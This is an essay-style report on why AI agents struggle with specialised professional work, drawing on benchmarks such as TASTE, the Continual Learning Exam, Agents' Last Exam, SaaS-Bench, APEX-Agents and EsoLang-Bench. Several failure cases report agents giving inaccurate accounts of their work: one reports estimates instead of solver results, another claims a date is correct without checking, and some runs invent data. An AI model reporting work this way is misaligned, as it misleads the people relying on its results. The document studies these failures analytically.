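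Comparing checkable and uncheckable work within one field is more informative. AI safety research is a small field that has both. On the checkable side, Anthropic built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each one searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, then repeated this many times. The rules barred them from training the model to copy Claude or any stronger model. A benchmark measured whether each fix had worked.

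### Judging research proposals

No benchmark can decide which of two research proposals is better, and the only available standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

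Usable labels were hard to get. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement was 68%. The final 92 pairs of proposals came from these confident judgements, and the scores within each pair differed by at least two points.

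The 77% is also an estimate, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, and counted how often the labelled winner got the higher score. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was statistically distinguishable from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models at general agent work.

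Some of the failures have mundane causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they had been told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, and its overall score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search.

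*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, also found a gap. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers published in four areas of AI. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a research community was working on, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches the community went on to pursue. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated the ones that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the models were not simply seeing opportunities that researchers had missed. The AI proposals trailed human papers most in expected success and least in presentation.

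Within AI safety research, then, agents can work on a problem by trial and error when a benchmark scores their attempts, but most models judge proposals no better than chance. This fits the second explanation, but neither result measures how fast models have improved at either kind of work, and the lack of a score may not be the cause of the difference. Researchers may judge proposals using experience that nobody has written down, in which case models would do badly even if developers tried to train them for the task. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models often just noted which techniques particular researchers liked.

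A proper test would be to train a model on thousands of such preferences and see whether it could judge new proposals. Collecting that many would take a lot of researchers' time. The schedule Baig and colleagues describe implies that their researchers spent about 90 hours in total on scoring and discussion, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final benchmark. At that rate, labeling 12,000 pairs would take one person about six years of full-time work.

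## Third explanation: expertise is unwritten, private or not retained

According to the third explanation, agents have read a field's public literature, but much of what its specialists know is in their heads or in files that their employers keep private. Agents therefore stay in the position of a newly qualified engineer, who has read the textbooks but usually needs months at a firm before being much use there. Haldar argues that much of the knowledge in most fields outside programming is unwritten or private, and that experts in those fields notice subtle patterns and remember similar cases but often can't fully explain what they do.

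Programmers publish descriptions of how they work as well as their code, which may partly explain why agents became good at programming first. The web has many code reviews, debugging guides and post-mortems (accounts of why a system failed), from which a model can learn that programmers run tests after changing code. According to Haldar, very little public text describes the day-to-day work of professionals in materials science, drug discovery, energy or manufacturing.

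### What public text leaves out

Some of the missing knowledge is tacit skill, which people have but can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of specialists who know which type of plot will reveal a particular pattern in the data. People without that skill can miss important trade-offs.

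Other knowledge is written down but kept private, such as the proprietary material and internal reports that hold some of what is known in tyre engineering. *TechRAG* (2026) warns that a general model's answers in this field may be too generic or may conflict with specialists' usual assumptions. Realistic private records are hard to get even for testing. The finance benchmark *Finch* draws on 15,000 spreadsheets and 500,000 emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

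Organisations also have local constraints that nobody has documented. Meta (2026) describes using agents on a data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, where important knowledge existed only in engineers' heads. Agents without this knowledge would "guess, explore, guess again" and often write code that compiled but was subtly wrong, according to a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta used AI to map tribal knowledge in large-scale data pipelines* (2026).

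Finally, specialists know what has already failed. A laboratory that works for three months on an approach that fails may publish nothing, so an agent that has read every published paper could try it again. Finished code likewise shows the design that worked but not the ones the team rejected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complained that his coding agent would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Researchers would find it hard to measure how much missing knowledge of unpublished failures reduces agents' performance, since they would first need a collection of those failures.

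### Recovering what experts know

If missing expertise causes the failures, an agent should do better when an expert supplies it. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested this in the video game Minecraft by letting an agent ask a human expert for help. The agent's success rate rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones. Sometimes the agent lacked a rule, such as needing a pickaxe to mine stone, and sometimes a strategy, such as digging down to find it. But public Minecraft guides cover both, so the experiment shows that expert help is useful but not that the knowledge was unwritten.

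Tacit knowledge may also be easier to recover than Polanyi's remark suggests, if someone has recorded experts at work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had produced a three-step guide by interviewing four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write down the steps that experts seemed to follow. They gave it 320 conversations that each ended in a mistake, along with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to each one.

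They then asked people with no experience of tutoring maths to reply to new mistakes, with one of the guides or none. On a ten-point scale, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the tutors' own guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with the guide based on conversations scored about the same as the experts. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations worked no better than the tutors' guide, so the improvement came from the recorded behaviour.

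Most of the extra improvement was in tone. The guide based on conversations included instructions to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement. Replies written with it were rated clearly more caring than those written with the tutors' guide, but not clearly more useful. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the findings held with other models. Arithmetic tutoring is very different from tyre design, and few technical fields are likely to have hundreds of recorded decisions with an expert's answer next to a beginner's. Still, a firm that wants an agent to learn its specialists' judgement may do better to record their decisions than to interview them.

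### Learning a private library from its code

Private knowledge is sometimes only a limited obstacle, because an agent can learn what it needs while it works. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Simon Willison (2026) had found by March 2026 that a coding agent "works just fine" in a codebase that uses libraries too private or too new to be in the training data. He had previously expected agents to push programmers towards the tools most common in that data. The agent read enough of the existing code to see how people used the library, then ran its own code and fixed what failed. For his own brand-new command-line tools, he told the agent to read their help text first.

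This is one programmer's experience, and he gives no success rates. But it fits the results in obscure programming languages, where agents did far better once they could run code. It covers private libraries, and undocumented conventions if the existing code follows them consistently. Meta's pipeline took this further, using more than 50 specialised agents to read every file and write 59 short guides for later agents. This raised the share of code modules with such guidance from 5% to 100%. Meta says this knowledge had previously existed only in engineers' heads, but the agents extracted it from the files, so much of it must have been implicit in the code.

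An agent can't learn from reading code why a team abandoned an earlier design if nobody recorded the reason. It also can't learn a specialist's judgment about which chart to use. And Willison's agents could test their guesses, which an agent can't do if only a specialist can tell whether its result is right.

Even when the relevant information is in the code, an agent may fail to combine it. In *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, Wespiser tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 past bugs in Jenkins, an open-source program with about 2 million lines of code. The model fixed 13 when the prompt described the change and named the files, and 12 when it had only the bug report, so finding the right files was rarely the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fixed 13 from the bug reports alone.

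One of the unfixed bugs let users delete a build (a run that compiles and tests software) while it was still in progress. The agent added a check to the command that users type, but other parts of Jenkins could still delete the build. The correct fix was in the delete function that all of those parts use. Wespiser recommends written records of design decisions and guides for newcomers. These might well help, but the information the agent needed here was in the code, so the failure looks more like trouble reasoning about a large system than a lack of written information.

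### What an agent keeps between sessions

A new employee can ask a colleague how something works and still know the answer next month. Retaining the answer is harder for an agent because developers normally freeze a model's weights, or parameters, before releasing it. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The agent holds what it learns during a session in its context, the text the model can read at once. When the session ends, the agent keeps only what it or its harness has saved elsewhere.

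Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write an agent's learning as:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the new experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s. With frozen weights, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ, so anything the agent keeps has to go into s.

Agents can also lose information during a long session. When the context is nearly full, the harness typically has the model write a summary and continue from that, a step called compaction. The summary may keep a decision but drop the reason for it, as happened with Patel's optimisation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that saving notes for later sessions works in essentially the same way. Newer models use such notes better, but some models give them too much weight. The essay describes Kimi K2.5 repeatedly bringing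 up a note unrelated to the conversation, while Claude ignored it.

Each time a model uses a note, it has to find it, read it and work out how to apply it. A change to the weights affects later responses without any lookup, and it can capture patterns that nobody has put into words. But people can easily inspect and correct a note, whereas changing the weights can overwrite other things the model knew. Researchers had found this problem in small neural networks by 1989. Transformer adds that if users' feedback changed the weights directly, malicious users could teach the model to behave badly.

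Keeping everything in the context would avoid both problems, but it takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel calculated how much for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, so a million tokens, or roughly an hour of video, would need 320 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 16 bits per parameter and it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have about 0.075 bits of storage per training token, about 35 million times less than the context uses per token. Newer designs need less memory for their context, but the comparison shows how heavily training compresses the data.

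### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they "build up context, interrogate their own failures", and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do simple podcast jobs, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could also improve during a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost that improvement when the session ended.

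He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would play well on the first try, however good the notes became. He therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even if developers collected more data on those jobs. He saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

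The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel made an exception for software engineering because so much of it is text, and Willison's experience suggests that written material can help an agent a great deal there. Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Patel had described a systems problem, which better management of memory and context could solve without a new way of learning.

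Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning if models became better at judging their own work and learned more from each example. He also thought that agents were usually limited more by getting confused or being bad at acting as agents than by lacking months of experience at the firm. In mid-2025, they couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and such experience would not be the main thing missing on a task that short.

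Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He argued that this made little sense if the companies were close to a model that could learn like a person.

By June 2026 he had a more concrete idea of how agents might learn on the job. He argued that keeping the equivalent of an employee's first six months in context, instead of updating the weights, would take too much memory and waste what models could learn from users about how organisations actually work. One remedy he discussed is on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the ordinary model trains to make the same predictions without that context. This needs no automatic check, but the teacher must have learned the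 right things during the session.

Patel suggested that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and then, if that person approved, transfer what it had learned into its weights. A year before suggesting this, he had seen no obvious way to do it. But in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he still maintained that agents that carry over only written notes from one session to the next could not do whole jobs as well as people.

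Researchers are also experimenting with models that change their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper in which a 27-billion-parameter model does this. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version to repair, which is a much narrower task than learning a job.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The Continual Learning Exam, released in October 2026, tests agents on linked professional assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Tasks have five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. CL-bench, an earlier test, puts the new knowledge in the prompt instead.

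In one task, the agent joins a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter. Next it adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the patched design for security, and writes a list of known faults for customers. Files and records from earlier steps remain available, and the harness can keep its notes from one task to the next, but the model's weights stay frozen.

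Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two runs. In the first, agents could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of all levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median gain was 5.3 percentage points, though one system did slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and completed 23 tasks in full, up from 8.

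These gains combine the effects of feedback and a second attempt, so they don't measure how much agents learned from earlier assignments. The pass rates at each level don't measure it either, because an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist and the checklists get longer at later levels. The last column of the table shows the expected pass rates for an agent that learned nothing and got each item right 98.76% of the time, a figure chosen to match Opus 5 at level 1.

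| Level | Average checklist items | Opus 5, one submission | Opus 5, feedback and a revision | Calculated, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 79% | 86% | 79% |
| 2 | 22 | 49% | 57% | 60% |
| 3 | 26 | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 31 | 25% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 37 | 20% | 23% | 19% |

Each percentage is the share of all 120 tasks that reached and passed that level. The calculation treats all items as equally hard and independent, which they surely aren't, but its result is close to Opus 5's actual results. Agents could therefore have learned little from one level to the next, or learned something useful while the work got harder.

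The choice of harness made a larger difference than feedback. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may be better at storing and reusing what the model learns, but the two harnesses differ in other ways, and Hermes-Agent used nearly twice as many tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring the value of retained knowledge by wiping the harness's memory before each task and keeping everything else the same. Without that comparison, the exam is good evidence that agents struggle with long series of linked assignments, but weak evidence that poor retention is the reason.

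## Fourth explanation: specialised work is harder and longer

In the Continual Learning Exam, longer checklists at the later levels could account for most of the fall in scores. The fourth explanation is that specialised work in general is harder for similar reasons. Specialists' projects have many steps, use software that few people know and have to meet strict standards, so agents would often fail them even if the field were as familiar as web development.

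There is a good case that rarity matters little in itself. Agents that could run code solved nearly every problem in obscure programming languages. Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking gains without the security material. In failed attacks on ciphers, the model had usually found the weakness but run out of time to exploit it. Agents also fail at mainstream work when the standard is strict. Android programming has millions of practitioners, but in September 2026 Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* listed GPT-6 Astra with a pass rate of only 28.0% on 30 Android programming tasks. Its average run got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution.

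### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right to finish it. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

An agent that is 98% reliable at each step is 1.4 times as likely to finish a 10-step task as one that is 95% reliable, but 22 times as likely to finish a 100-step task. The 98% agent has a half chance of finishing a 34-step task, while the 95% agent has the same chance at only 14 steps. A time horizon is based on this idea of the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

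The fourth explanation can therefore combine with the other three. Thin training data, a lack of practice or a missing piece of unwritten knowledge might each lower an agent's reliability by three percentage points per step. The difference would barely show in a short test, but the agent would almost never finish a long project. Length can also produce a large drop without any such disadvantage. If an agent stays 98% reliable at each step, its success rate falls from 82% to 13% when the task becomes ten times longer.

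The formula assumes that steps are independent, but real steps aren't. When errors cluster in certain tasks, fewer tasks fail than if the same number of errors were spread evenly. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its 100-step tasks and has a 96% chance of getting each step right on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 98%, but it finishes 51% of the tasks rather than the 13% the formula predicts.

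Recovery from errors matters even more. An agent that gets 98% of steps right and notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes leaves only 0.4% of steps wrong, and finishes 67% of 100-step tasks. An agent that gets 95% right and repairs half of its mistakes finishes only 8%. Error messages and failed tests help programming agents find mistakes, but a simulation with one wrong setting may run normally and produce a plausible number. Agents in specialised fields may therefore differ from programming agents more in how many mistakes they catch than in how many they make.

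### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is the broadest test of long professional projects. Sun and colleagues started with the 1,016 entries in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and kept those whose main output can be produced at a computer. They grouped this work into 51 subfields, then added four newer ones, making 55 subfields in 13 broader fields. Scripts grade more than 90% of the task types, whereas the Remote Labor Index, a similar test, relies on human judges.

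The public tasks fall into three tiers, with a few tasks in more than one. In the original June 2026 results, the best agent was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which fully completed 24.0% of the tasks overall.

| Tier | Tasks | Fully completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

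The decline across tiers is weak evidence about why agents fail, because the organisers describe the tiers partly by how well agents do. Near-Term contains tasks that current agents can partly complete, and Last-Exam contains tasks on which most agents complete nothing. Last-Exam, the hardest tier, includes moulding simulations and calculations of how silicon absorbs light, but it also includes extracting figures from a US company's annual report, and thousands of such reports are public. Full-Spectrum is more informative about specialised work in general, because the organisers designed it to include at least one task from each subfield.

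Individual failures show how strict the standards are. In the moulding simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the set-up in Moldex3D but reported estimates for some of the results instead of extracting them from the solver. The grader accepts a figure only if it is within 1% of the reference, and the agent scored 0.48 out of 1. In another task, the agent had to decide which of two readers had marked each of nine chest X-rays correctly. It filled in all the forms but examined only a few of the images in detail, and scored 0.33. When asked to transcribe an orchestral recording, it exported a MIDI file but apparently not the printed score. The grader gives zero for an incomplete package, however accurate the notes are.

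Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, but their breakdown of failures doesn't really support this. They had one model summarise each failed run of Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness and another sort the summaries by cause, leaving out runs that hit the time limit. Gaps in domain knowledge accounted for only 25% of the failures, even though the sorting instructions defined them generously, as any mistake an expert would have avoided. Invented data accounted for another 6%. In 47% the agent followed a bad plan or stopped early, and in 22% it carried out a sound plan badly. An agent can choose a bad plan because it doesn't know the field, so the true share caused by knowledge gaps may be higher. But most of these failures look more like poor project work than missing facts.

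Scores have risen quickly since June. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the team that runs the exam, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 30.6% of the 152 public tasks. On Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 147 of the original tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2%. The current version has 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Some of the latest rise comes from the change of tasks, since Opus 5.5 in the same harness scored about five points higher on the new set than on the old one. But the best result on nearly the same tasks still rose by more than half within a few months. Snorkel AI gives no scores by tier or field for the current version, so only the June results show where agents do badly.

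### SaaS-Bench

Agents do a large share of the work but rarely finish a task in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on business software used through a web browser. Its 106 tasks use 23 real open-source programs, including accounting systems, customer databases and project boards. All but seven tasks involve at least two programs, and most take more than 100 steps. Agents could work only through the browser and could not access the underlying databases or run scripts on the pages.

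Each task has weighted checkpoints, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right date. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 14 models, earned 43.9% of the checkpoint credit but completed only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.4 also completed four and earned 37.0% of the credit.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, and calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints would complete 54% of its tasks. This calculation assumes that the checkpoints are independent, which is clearly false for their own results. If Opus 4.7 had a 43.9% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete a 10-checkpoint task about once in 3,800 tries, and would probably complete none of the 106 tasks. It completed four because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

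One of their cases shows how an agent can notice an error and still fail to correct it. While processing an expense claim, Claude Opus 4.6 dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake and opened the bill to change it, but never checked that the change had worked, and then reported that the date was right. It earned 80% of the credit but did not complete the task.

In another case, the agent had to create an accounting record for a customer, Arcturus Digital. It instead created one for Elena Vasquez, the company's contact person, with the company name attached, and then added invoices and a payment to that record. A balance report displayed both names and the expected $55,000, so the agent concluded that everything was correct. The customer record was worth one point out of 33, but the agent lost ten points because later checks looked for records under the company's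 name. None of the nine models whose results Shi and colleagues list completed this task. An accountant would know to distinguish a company from a contact person, so the failure reflects some missing domain knowledge as well as the task's length.

All the models also did worse on later checkpoints than on earlier ones. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would harder work at the end of a task.

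### APEX-Agents

Law, banking and consulting have large public literatures, but their practitioners use private files and local conventions. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help build and test AI, compares agents across these three professions in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files, such as calculating a price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

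| Profession | Estimated hours per task | Requirements per task | Best agent | Average of eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 1.36 | 2.9 | 27.3% | 17.8% |
| Management consulting | 1.69 | 4.7 | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Corporate law | 2.40 | 4.6 | 25.9% | 17.1% |

The legal tasks take a person about 76% longer than the banking tasks, but agents did almost equally well on both. Agents scored lowest on the consulting tasks, which have the most requirements, though only slightly more than the legal tasks. The number of requirements is also a poor measure of how many steps a task takes, because a banking task may require only a single figure that depends on a long chain of calculations. These figures don't show an effect of length, but three professions are too few to rule one out.

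Vidgen and colleagues also ran every agent eight times on each task, which better tests whether failures are random slips. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the time on average. If it had a 23% chance on every task, it would pass 88% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and almost none all eight times. It actually passed 11.0% every time and 40.0% at least once, and failed the other 60% on every attempt. Compounding slips can explain why an agent passes a task only sometimes, but they are unlikely to explain eight failures out of eight unless the task is very long, and these tasks take only one to two hours. Those failures probably had a more systematic cause, such as a missing skill or a misunderstanding of what the task required.

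Newer agents do far better. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%. The best score in January was 24.0%, but the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. Mercor cut the test to 80 tasks per profession and clarified many of them, which raised scores. It also stopped giving credit to agents that offered several answers hoping one was right, which lowered scores. Neither page splits the new scores by profession.

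The revision also produced evidence about local knowledge. Mercor put some of the necessary information, such as which calculation a firm prefers, in emails and documents. Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, though it was told they might contain useful context. When it did search, its pass rate rose by 29.7%, the largest such gain of any model. The agent failed in these tasks because it didn't look for local conventions that somebody had written down.

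### Whether there is a penalty for specialisation at all

Low scores on specialised tests are evidence of a penalty only if agents do better on equally demanding mainstream work. When the same organisation tests both, the results often don't show this. On Mercor's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% in the three professions, 67.6% in software engineering and 61.8% in accounting, with margins of error of four to six points. Snorkel AI lists Gemini 4 Argon at 46.0% on legal work, 19.5% on manufacturing decisions and 16.3% on multi-file changes to open-source programs. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% on a set of scientists' own workflows but 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a software engineering benchmark.

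Results within mainstream programming vary just as widely. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. It succeeded in 92% of runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.0% on Android tasks, at an average of about 16 minutes each, which is lower than its score on Agents' Last Exam. The Rails and Android results come from different models, and the Android test is small, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Still, scores differ so much within mainstream programming that a low score in a niche field doesn't by itself require a special explanation.

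Test builders also choose tasks that are hard for current agents, so raw scores are a poor way to compare fields. In APEX-Agents, the professionals writing the tasks could run leading agents on their drafts and revise them in response. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on its benchmark, which includes software engineering. If builders in every field leave out easy tasks and adjust the difficulty until agents mostly fail, scores will look similar even if agents are much better in some fields than in others. These results therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out a penalty for specialisation.

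### Rarity, length or graphical software

The rarity of writing about a field doesn't explain its score well. Agents' Last Exam averages the partial-credit scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 across harnesses. Computational mathematics came out near the top, as expected, but so did agriculture and environment, with both fields at roughly 55–85%. Business and legal work came next at about 50–55%. Education was lowest at under 25%, although there is far more public writing about it than about most technical specialities. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers train models more on tool use in fields close to programming, which would favour the second explanation, but they don't test this. The ranking may also depend on very few tasks in some fields, since the current version has only two in education and two in law.

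The reversal is even clearer in SaaS-Bench. The eleven models that worked in all six of its domains earned an average of 45.7% of the credit for managing a small food producer's supply chain, but only 29.2% in software engineering and project management. Supply-chain management is presumably rarer in training data, although nobody has counted. The software tasks also mostly involve using project boards and documentation systems through a browser, which is a different skill from writing code.

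Task length fits these results better. In the four text-only domains, which include software, 72 of the 74 tasks took more than 100 steps. Of the 32 tasks with images or documents, mostly in food production and media, only 19 did. Across the benchmark, the average score falls from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the most steps.

However, the number of steps is partly a result of failure. Shi and colleagues counted the steps in Opus 4.6's own runs, and a struggling agent takes more of them. When Vidgen and colleagues compared passed and failed runs by the same agent on the same task, the successful runs were about six steps shorter. The number of checkpoints is a better measure because the designers fixed it in advance. Scores fall from 65% on tasks with six or fewer checkpoints to 27% on those with 18 or more. But tasks with more checkpoints usually involve more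 programs too, so these scores don't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

The scores in Agents' Last Exam do not show a penalty for graphical software, which is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 24.0% of all 152 tasks and 23.3% of the 105 that an agent can attempt from a command line alone, which implies that it completed about 26% of the remaining 47. Sun and colleagues also attribute only 4% of Opus 4.7's failures to trouble with the interface. Agents often wrote a script instead of using the intended program. They could not do this in SaaS-Bench, where GPT-5.5 completed only 1.9% of the tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different to show how much of the lower score was due to working in a browser.

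The published data can't separate these causes, because the fields differ in task length, software and strictness of grading. The field averages in Agents' Last Exam don't account for how long the work takes a person. Even knowing the length would not be enough. An agent that is 98% reliable per step completes 13% of 100-step tasks, and an agent that is 95% reliable per step completes 13% of 40-step tasks, so the same completion rate could result from longer work or from the agent's weakness in the field. To distinguish the two, researchers need tasks that differ only in how rare the setting is.

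## The same problems in common and rare programming languages

EsoLang-Bench comes close to such a test. Sharma and Chopra set the same 80 problems in every language, so the algorithm stays fixed while the language changes. Before running any model, they sorted the problems into four levels of 20 by how complicated a solution would be. The easy level includes reversing a string, while the hardest includes the Josephus problem, in which every kth person in a circle is removed and the program has to work out who remains.

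Besides Brainfuck, Whitespace and Shakespeare, the benchmark uses Befunge-98, in which execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of characters, and Unlambda, which has functions but no variables. By GitHub's topic counts, Python has between about 340 and 62,000 times as many public repositories as each of these languages. The top models solved every problem in Python but scored between 0% and 11.2% in each of the five languages, and they solved only easy problems. The highest score came from solving nine of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and none of the other 60.

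The usual ways of helping a model made little difference. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which is within the noise. Even this small gain may overstate what the models learned, because the published list of examples includes problems from the test itself, such as printing "Hello World". With eight attempts per problem, every model still scored zero in three of the five languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), an earlier study of four other languages (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815), also describes models as generalising poorly to such languages.

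### One task in Python and in Brainfuck

A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell right or left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character into it and `.` prints it. Square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell reaches zero.

This Python program adds two single digits:

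```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same, as long as the answer is below 10:

```brainfuck
,>++++++[<-------->-],[<+>-]<.
```

Both programs turn the input 34 into 7. A computer stores the character 3 as the number 51 and the character 4 as 52. The Brainfuck program reads the 3 into the first cell and subtracts 48 by taking away 8 six times. It then reads the 4 and adds its 52 to the first cell one unit at a time. The first cell then holds 55, the code for the character 7.

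With the input 57, the Python program prints 12 but the Brainfuck program prints `<`, the character with code 60. The benchmark's addition problem is harder, because its tests include −50 plus −25 and 999 plus 1. A solution must read minus signs and multi-digit numbers, carry from one digit to the next, and store numbers too large for one cell. Brainfuck has no commands for any of this, so a correct program is very long. Sharma and Chopra estimate that fewer than 0.1% of Brainfuck programs online contain this kind of decimal arithmetic.

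### Invalid syntax and wrong logic

When GPT-5.2 had one attempt at each problem, the interpreters (the software that runs the programs) rejected 15–20% of its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs as invalid, and another 35–60% ran but gave wrong answers. They rejected 90–100% of its Whitespace and Unlambda programs.

Sharma and Chopra attribute this contrast to models having seen enough Brainfuck in training to learn its syntax but not to reason in it, and too little Whitespace to learn even the syntax. But the languages' grammars could explain much of the difference. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores every character except the eight commands and rejects a program only if its brackets don't match, so it is hard to write an invalid program. Shakespeare also doesn't fit their explanation well. It has the fewest repositories of the five languages, yet Sharma and Chopra report on the benchmark's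 website that 59.2% of the errors in Shakespeare came from programs that started running and then failed.

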